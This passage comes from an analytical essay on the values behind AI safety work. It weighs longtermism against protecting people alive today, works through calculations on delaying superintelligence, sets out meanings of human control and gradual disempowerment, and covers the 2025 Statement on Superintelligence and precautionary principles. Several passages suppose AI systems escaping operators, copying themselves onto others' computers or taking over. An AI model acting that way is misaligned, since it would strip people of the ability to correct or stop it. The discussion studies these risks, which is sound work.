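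Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, try to reach a similar conclusion from weaker assumptions. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, which they take to begin perhaps a century from now. In their most modest scenario, humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species lasts, and 100 trillion people are still to be born. If humanity settled the Milky Way, the number could be a trillion trillion trillion. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of that would add 100 million trillion trillion lives to the expected total, so the largest scenarios dominate the sum.

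They compare efforts to help the far future with bednets against malaria, which save a life for about $4,000. Suppose a project would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. A longtermist who counts 100 trillion future people would value it at 100 million lives, which would cost $400 billion to save with bednets. Someone who counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today would value it at 8,200 lives, or about $33 million. Both should fund the project if it costs $10 million, but only the longtermist should if it costs $10 billion.

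Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, doubts that the large number of future people settles many real decisions. For more distant centuries, the chance of having an influence may shrink faster than the population grows. Good and bad effects may also cancel out, and people may not know about the actions that would help most. These doubts apply much less to arguments about the next few decades.

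### The argument that needs no future people

Elliott Thornley wrote *Summary*, a condensed version of Greaves and MacAskill's paper arguing for longtermism, for the institute that published the paper. But in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on preventing disasters even if future generations don't matter at all.

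They use the method US agencies use to judge road safety rules. The agencies estimate how much people would pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, often by looking at the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, they would together pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. This is the "value of a statistical life", and $11.8 million was the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021.

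Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, of which AI safety and governance might take up to $10 billion. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. The benefit is worth $646 billion even if each life is valued at only $7 million and the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounted by 7% a year. About 80% of it would go to Americans alive today, so the package passes the cost-benefit test even if only they count.

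The weakest number is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The figure is a guess, though they consider it a cautious one.

The whole risk is far larger than the part this package would remove. A 1% chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to 82 million expected deaths, more than die of all causes in a year. In the United States alone, which has 340 million people, the same chance amounts to 3.4 million expected deaths. If preventing each death is worth about $13 million, roughly the 2021 figure adjusted for inflation, removing the risk would be worth $44 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

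That figure shows the size of the danger but would be a poor guide to how much to spend. It comes to $130,000 per person, which most families couldn't pay, and the agencies' estimates usually concern risks of about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times smaller than this one. But by the same method, a programme that removed one hundredth of the risk would be worth $440 billion.

Bloggers had already made the case without the economics. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, Scott Alexander (2022) wrote that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know" within a few decades, and he thought it odd to introduce this danger by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, argued in a 2022 forum post, *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, that a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes was enough to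 make it a priority. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, written for a political audience, described curbing existential risk as something that seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

Most of these writers were advising effective altruists or longtermists on how to persuade other people. Their arguments show that nobody needs longtermism to justify work on AI safety, but not how many researchers do the work for the sake of people alive today.

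### What scientists say about their reasons

Some of the field's well-known scientists say they worry about their own families. Geoffrey Hinton told an interviewer in 2025 that at 77 he had little to fear for himself, but that he didn't like to think about what could happen to his children, nieces and nephews. Yoshua Bengio has said that he changed the direction of his research after ChatGPT appeared because he worried about the future of his children and grandson.

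*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites Stuart Russell among the people who compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. The comparison holds even without considering future people, because everyone alive today would be at risk.

Someone who rejected longtermism could accept all three scientists' reasons. But a speaker may mention his grandson because audiences understand that more easily than a calculation about galaxies. A child born in the 2020s could also live into the next century, so concern for grandchildren extends some way into the future.

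Academics who reject longtermism can still think extinction would be terrible. Émile Torres, one of longtermism's harshest critics, argues in *Human Extinction* (2023) that extinction would be bad because of what it would do to the people who went through it, and that the absence of later generations would add nothing to the harm. Neither Torres nor Thorstad is a safety researcher in the sense used here, so their views show that this position is coherent but not that it is common in the field.

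Even people who take longtermism seriously mention their own survival. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom writes that he is 58 and that the race towards superintelligence affects his chances of living to 65. A survey could ask safety researchers whether they would think their work just as important if an AI catastrophe would kill billions of people but leave enough survivors to rebuild. Those who say yes are mainly motivated by protecting people alive today.

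### How many lives a delay would save or lose

Techno-optimists want to develop advanced AI quickly, partly because people will die waiting for the cures it might produce. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might prevent some of those deaths.

Let *q* be the share of each year's deaths that advanced AI would prevent, and *d* the amount by which a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction. The delay loses 60 million × *q* lives and saves 8.2 billion × *d*. It saves lives on balance only if *d* is greater than 60 million × *q* / 8.2 billion, or about 0.73*q* percentage points:

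| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.73 points |
| 50% | 0.37 points |
| 10% | 0.07 points |

For example, a year's delay might lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.5%, which would save 41 million people on average. If AI would prevent every death, 60 million people would die because of the delay, so it would do more harm than good. If AI would prevent only half of deaths, 30 million would die because of the delay, and it would be worthwhile. Two people who count only the living could therefore disagree about the delay because one expects AI medicine to save more lives. A longtermist who accepted Bostrom's 2003 figures would favor the delay in both cases, because it would need to lower the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point to be worthwhile.

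This calculation counts lives rather than years of life, so a death at 90 matters as much as a death at 9. It assumes that new treatments would reach everyone at once, which overstates the harm of delay because trials and manufacturing take years. It also leaves out wars and pandemics that might kill people during the wait, which understates that harm. It treats extinction as the only bad outcome, but an AI system could instead kill some people or leave everyone alive under a dictator.

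### Bostrom's case for a shorter wait

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom makes the calculation in years of life, taking a "person-affecting" view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a probability *x* of killing everyone increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

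The 97% figure isn't a recommendation. People can also wait, and Bostrom's next model lets them. Each year of waiting allows safety work to reduce the risk, but some people die before they can benefit. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula gives these waiting times:

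| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk each year | Removes 10% | Removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Launch now | Launch now | 1.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. Bostrom adds that researchers will probably learn most once they can study the finished system. He recommends moving quickly until that system exists, then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before fully releasing it.

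A longtermist with the same assumptions about safety work could wait much longer to launch superintelligence. Suppose she cares only whether humanity survives, other dangers add a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove those dangers. If the AI risk starts at 10% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, she should wait about 22 years, whereas the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to launch now. If the AI risk starts at 50%, she should wait about 38 years, compared with nine under Bostrom's formula.

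Bostrom may not have changed his mind since 2003, when *Astronomical Waste* said that someone who cares mainly about existing people must balance the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his 2014 book, also notes that this perspective favours speed. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, reached the more worrying result that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

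### Objections to the calculation

The model's annual death rate of 1 in 40 is too high for a short wait. It would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom chose it because it gives an average of 40 more years of life, but real deaths are concentrated in old age, and most people alive today won't die for decades. With the actual rate of about 0.73% a year, the best wait under his formula is about five years if the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. That is still much shorter than the longtermist's 22 years.

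Average life expectancy also doesn't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom could instead stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill nearly 97% of people would then still raise average life expectancy, because the survivors would live so long. Hardly anyone who wants to protect people alive today would accept such a launch.

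Bostrom's comparison with surgery has a similar problem. He likens superintelligence to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. But a company that launches a superintelligence makes the patient's choice for 8.2 billion people, most of whom nobody has asked. These people also have different interests. By his formula, if safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with a one in ten chance of dying within the year should want to launch once the risk is below 48%. A healthy 30-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is about one in a thousand, should want to wait until the risk is far below 1%. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have reason to prefer an earlier date than the young. He adds that people also care about their grandchildren and their parents, and thinks these concerns might roughly cancel out.

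In the forum discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one critic accused the paper of "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". The critic expected people to quote it in favour of acceleration anyway, and pointed out that ordinary people want things that a sum of life-years leaves out, such as a world they can understand. The reply was that the paper examines one part of a more plausible moral view, and that the author might not endorse its conclusion all things considered. According to a note at the start of the forum version, he had planned to study the longtermist perspective too, but might never do so.

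Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent. Bostrom says that it doesn't support any particular policy, but he lists fourteen ways in which a pause could do harm and only two in which calls for one could help, so readers could easily read it as Haggstrom does. Anyone who wants a long delay would still need to address the harms Bostrom lists, such as secret projects and a stronger police state, whatever their view of future people.

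### Whether the agreement hides different values

In a reply to Alexander's post, William MacAskill called agreement between people who count only the living and people who count future generations "a very fragile state of affairs". He compared it to telling people to eat less meat for their health. Some may replace beef with chicken, which is bad for animals because it takes many more chickens to produce the same amount of meat. Similarly, people who came to AI safety to save their own lives might learn how much longer superintelligence could let them live, decide that the risk was small in comparison, and become accelerationists. Bostrom's paper, published four years later, includes calculations that support this reasoning.

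Alexander thought that such conflicts rarely affect real decisions. To make the two views disagree, he had to imagine an option nobody has, rescuing a billion people from poverty with certainty, and compare it with a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist prefers the chance of preventing the war.

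Shulman and Thornley also argue that a longtermist government would build refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation, although these would save hardly anyone alive today. It would also pay for safety measures too expensive to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. In the extreme, it might cut pensions and medical care to fund them, which Shulman and Thornley don't think a democracy would accept. They call this the "overshoot" of the longtermist argument.

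They expect the extra spending to achieve fairly little, because the most effective measures are taken first and leave less risk for later ones to remove. Suppose an engineered germ has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of spread would remove half a percentage point. But if a detection system has already halved the chance that an outbreak destroys civilisation, the same laboratories would remove only a quarter of a percentage point. This suggests that the two views will mostly recommend the same spending for now. The argument doesn't help people decide when to build a superintelligence, where one person can choose to launch now and another to wait 22 years based on the same numbers.

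Longtermists still share more than a conclusion with Hinton and Torres, because they too care whether people alive today die. Sunstein's defenders of endangered species, by contrast, may not care about one another's reasons. If longtermists disagree with Hinton or Torres, they disagree about what else matters and how much, and they will sometimes sacrifice the protection of people alive today for a larger number of future people.

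### Present lives against the four checks

Protecting people alive today meets the test of extent more easily than any value considered so far. Longtermists, rationalists, techno-optimists, national-security experts and the Chinese scientists who signed the joint statements all think that killing billions of people would be terrible. Researchers concerned mainly with present injustice can accept this value too, though they may say that people are already dying of neglect. All these groups hold the value, but they give it different weights.

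Protecting people alive today fits the motives that some people, such as Hinton, Bengio and Jacob Coxon, have given for their work. The motives of strong longtermists are harder to judge. In Greaves and MacAskill's most modest scenario, people alive today make up less than 0.01% of those at stake, so they hardly affect the calculation. But few people care about others in proportion to such numbers, and a longtermist with a young daughter probably worries about her too.

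Wanting to protect people alive today does little to distinguish AI safety researchers from other people. Shulman and Thornley's argument is persuasive because it relies on the same standards that governments apply to car crashes. If they are right, safety researchers give human life no unusual weight and differ from other people mainly in how likely they think a catastrophe is. Concern for future generations would set the field apart better. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, only 23% of people thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that left some survivors, though this rose to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

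The goal of protecting people alive today gives fairly clear guidance once people agree on the facts. Someone with this goal would support delaying AI by a year if that lowered the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, but not if it lowered the risk by only 0.01 points and AI would prevent half of all deaths. A longtermist would accept both delays. The goal gives less guidance when the interests of the living conflict, as when an 85-year-old's last chance of a cure means a greater risk to a child.

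## Keeping humans in control of their future

A superintelligence could take over the world without killing anyone. If it kept everyone healthy, a researcher who only wanted to protect people alive today would have little to object to, but many others would think humanity had lost something it had a right to keep. Engineers treat human control as a technical problem and work on monitoring, restricted access and off switches, but why people should stay in control, and which people should, are questions about values.

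### Three meanings of human control

"Human control" can mean at least three things:

- Operator control: the people who run an AI system can correct it or switch it off. This is usually what Chinese scientists mean by "controllable".
- Human authority: humanity keeps the power to decide its own future.
- Public say: the people whom AI affects have a say in whether and how anyone builds it.

Any of these can exist without the others, as four imaginary cases show:

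| Case | Operator control | Human authority | Public say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dictator owns perfectly obedient AI | Yes | Disputed, since one man decides for everyone | No |
| Companies run by obedient AI push people out of the economy | Yes | No | In form only, because votes change little |
| Voters approve a superintelligence, which then escapes | No | No | Yes |
| A student releases a minor AI program that copies itself and that nobody can delete | No | Yes | No |

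Suppose a dictator's engineers can correct any of his AI systems at any time. Nearly everyone in the country still has as little influence over the future as they would if a machine ruled them, although someone who fears only rule by machines could say that humans are in charge.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even autocrats have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and therefore some public acceptance. They think investment in schooling and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. A ruler whose machines worked, fought and produced his revenue would have much less reason to invest in his people. Better techniques for making AI obey its operators would help him, so a researcher who wants the public to have a say can't be satisfied with operator control alone.

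### Russell and Bengio on why people should decide

Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives a reason for letting people keep an off switch. Suppose a machine's goal is to do what its owner prefers, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. An action it could take has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first, and she blocks the action whenever it would hurt her, the average rises to 6. In general, if *U* is the value of the action to her, asking is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the average of *U* (acting at once) or 0 (doing nothing).

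If she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, asking is worth 6 − 10*e* points, which is better than acting at once as long as she is wrong less than 40% of the time. If she is wrong more often, the machine serves her better by acting without asking, and a machine that already knew her preferences would gain nothing by asking. This argument supports operator control only as a way for people to get what they want. But Russell seems to want more for people than that, because he also worries in the book that those who leave everything to helpful machines will lose their skills and independence.

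Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AI systems that can't harm people, and he says the public must also have "a much stronger say in decisions that will shape our collective future" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The second request suggests that he values public involvement for more than preventing harm, although he may favour it partly because he expects the public to be more cautious than the companies. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio co-wrote, warns that humanity could end up marginalised or extinct, which implies that people could survive and still suffer a great loss.

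### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit and his co-authors describe how humans could lose control gradually, without AI systems having to conspire or rebel. Most stories about losing control involve machines suddenly seizing power.

People influence the economy deliberately, through strikes, boycotts and votes, but also because it depends on their labour and spending. Household spending makes up about 70% of US national income, and about 60% of national income pays for labour. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they can do useful work. If AI systems did nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, companies that kept human managers would lose to companies that didn't. Wages would fall, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

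The same process could weaken democracy. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would depend less on its citizens and have less reason to listen to them. The companies could use their growing wealth to oppose laws that protect human jobs, and AI systems could shape what people read and believe, which would make it harder to organise resistance. Operators might still be able to switch off their own systems, but any who did would go out of business. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that it is "not sufficient" to make each AI system do what its designers intend, and that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process.

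People can share the authors' values without believing this forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios and observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters who saw their wages collapse might also demand limits while they still had the power to impose them. Kulveit and his co-authors expect companies to use their money to weaken such resistance, but they can't know that the resistance would fail.

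### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be safe and controllable and the project has "strong public buy-in". These conditions address both operators' control of the system and the public's say in whether it is built. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reproduces an introductory paragraph that also mentions human disempowerment and the loss of freedom and dignity.

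Both conditions must hold before anyone lifts the prohibition:

| | The public supports building it | The public opposes building it |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientists agree that it is safe and controllable** | Governments may lift the prohibition | The prohibition stays |
| **Scientists do not agree** | The prohibition stays | The prohibition stays |

A signatory who accepts the wording thinks the public should be able to refuse a superintelligence even if scientists consider it safe. Fear of an accident can't easily explain that view. But the public can't approve a superintelligence that scientists consider unsafe, so it has only a veto.

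"Buy-in" is a weak word for consent. It could mean a majority in a poll, a vote in a legislature or the agreement of most countries, and a company could win it through advertising. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, remembers hearing there that "we need to sell the public on AGI" so that people wouldn't stop the company from building it. A successful campaign like that would meet the buy-in condition without giving anyone much control.

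*The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post about a paper co-written by Hahrie Han, criticizes many people in AI for wanting democracy without the politics. A poll can show that most people approve of a superintelligence, but someone must still decide who owns it, who receives the profits and who may switch it off. Voters usually disagree about these decisions, and parties and legislatures exist largely to settle such disagreements.

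### Who signed and who declined

More than 15,000 people signed the open letter on the first day, and by mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures. Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Nate Soares signed, as did Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, an adviser to the Pope and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The field has only a few thousand researchers, so most signatories can't be safety researchers, and the total is poor evidence of what the field values.

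Russell defended the Statement as no more than a call for "adequate safety measures", since the people building the technology themselves see a real chance that it will wipe out humanity. This defense does not rely on what the Statement says about the public.

The heads of the leading American AI companies didn't sign, though Max Tegmark, the institute's president, writes in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that he invited all of them. He sees the refusals as evidence of a split between people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race. The split is over policy, and both sides may value human control. One reader, annoyed by the post, favoured global coordination but thought that a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own.

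Another commenter, apparently an OpenAI employee, declined to sign because superintelligence has no agreed definition and because a prohibition might drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret. An unnamed commenter replied that the signatories hadn't asked for any particular law, and that biologists paused some genetic research in 1975 without a law requiring it.

A third commenter, who had signed the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, would happily have signed the new one if it had contained only the safety condition. This person distrusted polls and referendums, citing smallpox vaccines and seatbelt laws as good things the public once opposed. Others who also wanted AI to be safe replied that people could have a collective say without a referendum. The commenter supported democratic input, but not a rule that nobody may do anything the public doesn't want.

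People can also agree with a statement without signing it. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* lists the reasons alignment researchers gave for not signing a similar statement they agreed with. Some wanted different wording, some didn't consider themselves experts, and some wanted to save their political influence for later. Tegmark also mentions an employee of a leading company who would have signed but feared for his career.

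### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

On 15 September 2026, the Future of Life Institute brought nearly 300 people to Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), one of the 33 principles the institute issued in March for its "pro-human" movement is that humans must remain in charge of AI. The speakers included Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Steve Bannon, a nationalist who once advised Trump.

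Sanders warned that AI could escape human control and complained that the public has had "virtually no input" into its development. He wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence and hoped that Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon also attacked the power of technology executives, but he wanted to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories and stop the exchange of chips and knowledge with China. Texas Public Radio reports that he also called for a national regulator. Both men want to take decisions away from the companies, but they disagree about whether to make any of those decisions jointly with China.

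Neither man is a safety researcher, so their speeches suggest that appealing to human control does little to distinguish researchers from other people. The same institute organised the assembly and the Statement, which may explain some of the shared language. But the idea is also popular outside its events. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters in which more than eight in ten supported human oversight of AI. The institute campaigns for this view and asked people to choose between opposing statements, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

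### An end in itself or a means

Someone who values human control for its own sake, not only for safety, would say that a slave with a kind master is still not free.

Kulveit and his co-authors defend control on both grounds. They imagine an economy in which people stay as rich as they are now but lose most of their influence, and call this an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chooses. They say that AI systems producing most of human culture is "not obviously bad in and of itself". In that case they defend control as a safeguard, because they worry that people would find it harder to correct harmful ideologies.

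Their argument about the economy is also partly tied to effective altruism. They describe the loss as one of human potential and cite Toby Ord, who helped start the movement. Someone who never thinks about humanity's potential could still object to being ruled without consent.

Control can also serve as insurance. Nobody knows exactly what a good future would look like, so people may want to keep the ability to change course even when things are going well. An interviewer could separate this reason from a belief in self-government by asking researchers whether they would object to an AI system that was certain to govern well forever. An objection would point to a belief in self-government, since there would be nothing left to insure against. None of the surveys discussed so far asked this question.

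### AI successors and AI welfare

Some people would accept AI successors. Huang Tiejun's hope that humanity would merge into a "superbrain" comes close to this view. A supporter could argue that if AI systems became wiser, kinder and happier than people, keeping humans in charge would be mere favouritism towards our own species. They could also compare AI successors to children, whom parents expect to take over from them.

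One reply is that nobody knows whether such systems would have experiences, so humanity might hand the future to machines that enjoy nothing. A commenter in the forum thread *Wei Dai's Shortform* goes further and doubts that building an AI more capable than humanity will ever be acceptable, unless the AI continues humanity in some way, as an uploaded human mind might. This exception suggests that the commenter cares more about continuity than about biology.

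A different reply is that the public should have a say. Even if it would be good for AIs to succeed humans, a few engineers have no right to choose that for everyone. A supporter of AI successors could accept this and try to persuade the public. If people agreed, they would be using their authority to give it up, like a parliament that votes to abolish elections.

Another objection is that AI systems may deserve moral consideration. If a system can suffer or has wishes, permanent control over it could resemble slavery. Giving AI systems equal political rights would create a different problem, because developers can copy them quickly. If every person and every AI system had one vote, and there were ten systems per person, people would hold about 9% of the votes. Someone who cares about both humans and AI systems might therefore prefer not to build systems that might deserve moral consideration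 until people know how to treat them.

CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran a 2026 survey that offers limited evidence on this subject. The group questioned a panel of 14 researchers and collected 1,444 votes across 15 questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the forum voters, 89% agreed that compassion should be among the traits that alignment work promotes. They were most divided over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering.

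Most of the panel focused on risks of extreme suffering, and one reader counted about five members who mainly studied animal welfare or digital minds. The reported results show that some people close to the field care about non-humans. They don't cover human control, so they don't show how many safety researchers would give it up for the sake of AI systems.

### Fear of control by a few

Some people fear a small group with obedient AI more than AI that escapes. Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement on Superintelligence, objected that enforcing a prohibition would require a global organisation with enormous power. thezvi replied that other arrangements are possible, and another defender pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without concentrating such power. Enforcing a prohibition in every country would probably be harder than those bans suggest, but Ball's objection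 doesn't show that a world authority is the only option.

Many researchers worry about both losing control of AI and concentrated power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors list both among the problems that a slower approach would give society time to solve, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But reducing one danger sometimes increases the other. Suppose a single international project has a 2% chance of losing control of its AI and a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny, while competition between several companies has an 8% chance of leading to loss of control and a 3% chance of leading to tyranny.

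Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should prefer competition, because the combined risk is 11% instead of 12%. Someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad as loss of control, perhaps because people might eventually overthrow a tyrant, should prefer the single project. With tyranny given half weight, the single project's risk score is 7, compared with 9.5 for competition. The two people give opposite advice even though they both value human control and agree about the probabilities.

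### Human control against the four checks

Operator control comes closest to being shared widely enough to count as a common value. Every main group wants people to be able to correct dangerous systems, though some researchers doubt that complete obedience is desirable. Human authority also has wide support, but Huang's early writing is a reason not to assume that everyone shares it. Giving the public a say has the weakest support. Bengio and Jacob Coxon want it, and Dario Amodei says society must have a say, but some people who care about safety reject a public veto.

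Concern for human control helps explain why some researchers act. Coxon objected to companies gambling with other people's lives without their consent, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave democratic decision-making as a reason for signing the July letter. Kulveit and his co-authors chose to study a slow loss of human influence, which most of the field had neglected. Because they also think this loss could end in extinction, their choice of subject doesn't prove that they value control for its own sake.

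Wanting humans to stay in control does little to distinguish AI safety researchers from other people. Sanders, Bannon and most American voters support some version of it. Researchers may be unusual in how seriously they take the possibility of losing control to AI, but that is mainly a belief about what AI could do rather than a value.

The goal of keeping humans in control clearly rules out building a superintelligence that nobody could correct, but it is much less clear about who should control a system that people can correct. A researcher who wants the public to have a say would refuse to build even a safe superintelligence for a dictator, while one who cares only that operators can control the system would have no reason to refuse.

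## Caution about outcomes that cannot be undone

Many AI safety researchers think people should take extra care before risking a permanent loss. A company can withdraw a chatbot that gives bad advice, but nobody can bring back an extinct species or recall an AI system that has spread beyond its owners' reach. This caution could be a value in its own right, or a decision rule that people adopt for the sake of their children, their country or humanity's distant future.

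### Weak and strong precaution

The usual starting point is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Governments agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is a weak precautionary principle because it covers only cost-effective measures and leaves governments free to decide what to do.

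Under a strong precautionary principle, uncertainty about a danger is a reason to act, and people who create a risk often have to prove that it is acceptable. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) traces the idea's first international recognition to a 1982 United Nations charter, under which activities shouldn't go ahead until people fully understand their possible harms. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and activists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and declared that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof.

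Suppose scientists disagree about whether a new AI model could copy itself onto other people's computers. Under the weak principle, a government couldn't cite their disagreement as a reason to put off inexpensive tests. Under the strong principle, the company couldn't release the model until it had shown that copying was very unlikely or harmless.

Neither principle gives much reason for caution to someone who is sure there is no threat. According to The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up*, Trump dismissed the dangers that Amodei and others raised as something that "won't happen". He may care about irreversible harm as much as they do but not expect any.

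### Gardiner's conditions and Sunstein's two principles

The most cautious rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Nobody could follow it all the time. Someone who did would never cross a busy road to meet a friend for lunch, because crossing could kill them and staying put would at worst mean missing lunch.

Gardiner (2004), a philosopher who writes about climate change, would therefore restrict the precautionary principle to decisions that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls:

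1. The people deciding don't know the relevant probabilities, or have good reason to doubt them.
2. They care little about what they could gain by taking the risk.
3. They face outcomes that they find unacceptable.

He thinks one can reasonably argue that climate change meets all three. Some of the predicted outcomes are catastrophic, nobody knows how likely abrupt changes are, and stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who said that if the United States permanently lost 2% of its income, Americans would be twice as rich in 2062 instead of 2060.

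AI meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes if it could kill everyone. It probably meets the condition about probabilities too, since researchers' estimates differ so widely, though some researchers would disagree. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports that the institute's research scientists expect an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. People who are that confident don't need a special rule for uncertainty, such as the precautionary principle, to oppose developing it.

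The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Techno-optimists care a great deal about new medicines and the end of poverty, so they can't use Gardiner's rule to reject AI altogether. But a delay would only postpone most of these gains, as in Schelling's example, although some people would die in the meantime. A techno-optimist could therefore accept the rule as an argument for building advanced AI later, but not for never building it.

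Other philosophers doubt that Gardiner has found the right rule, or that there is one. *There is no core to precaution* describes various precautions people take in navigation and argues that no single formula could cover them all. Hopster does defend a precautionary rule for decisions that cost-benefit analysis can't settle, but only if the threat is a realistic possibility. Much of the public argument about AI is over whether losing control of it meets that standard.

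Sunstein rejects the strong principle but thinks some harms call for extra care. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed two narrower principles. One of them, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, applies when a harm is permanent and regulators don't know how large or likely it is. Under it, regulators should buy an "option", paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. Similarly, a house buyer might pay a deposit to hold a house while a surveyor checks the roof.

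His Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle is to take special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. One reason is that people tend to underestimate how much a catastrophic loss matters, even after allowing for its low probability. The other is that regulators sometimes face uncertainty, where they don't know the odds, and not just risk, where they do.

### What a delay can teach

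Suppose a company could build an advanced AI system now, with a 95% chance of benefits worth 100 and a 5% chance of an irreversible loss of 1,000. On average, building now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. The company could instead wait while researchers study whether the system is safe. Waiting loses 5 because the benefits are delayed. If the researchers find out for certain, the company will build only a safe system, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 100 − 5 = 90. If they learn nothing and the company builds the system anyway, waiting is worth 45 − 5 = 40.

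| Choice | If the system is safe | If it is dangerous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, find out, build only if safe | 95 | −5 | 90 |
| Wait, learn nothing, build anyway | 95 | −1,005 | 40 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dispute about waiting therefore depends on what the researchers would learn. Strict maximin, strangely, favours never building, because even a study that worked perfectly would still mean a loss of 5 if the system turned out to be dangerous. Gardiner's condition about gains avoids this result, since a company that might gain 100 has a reason to care about that gain.

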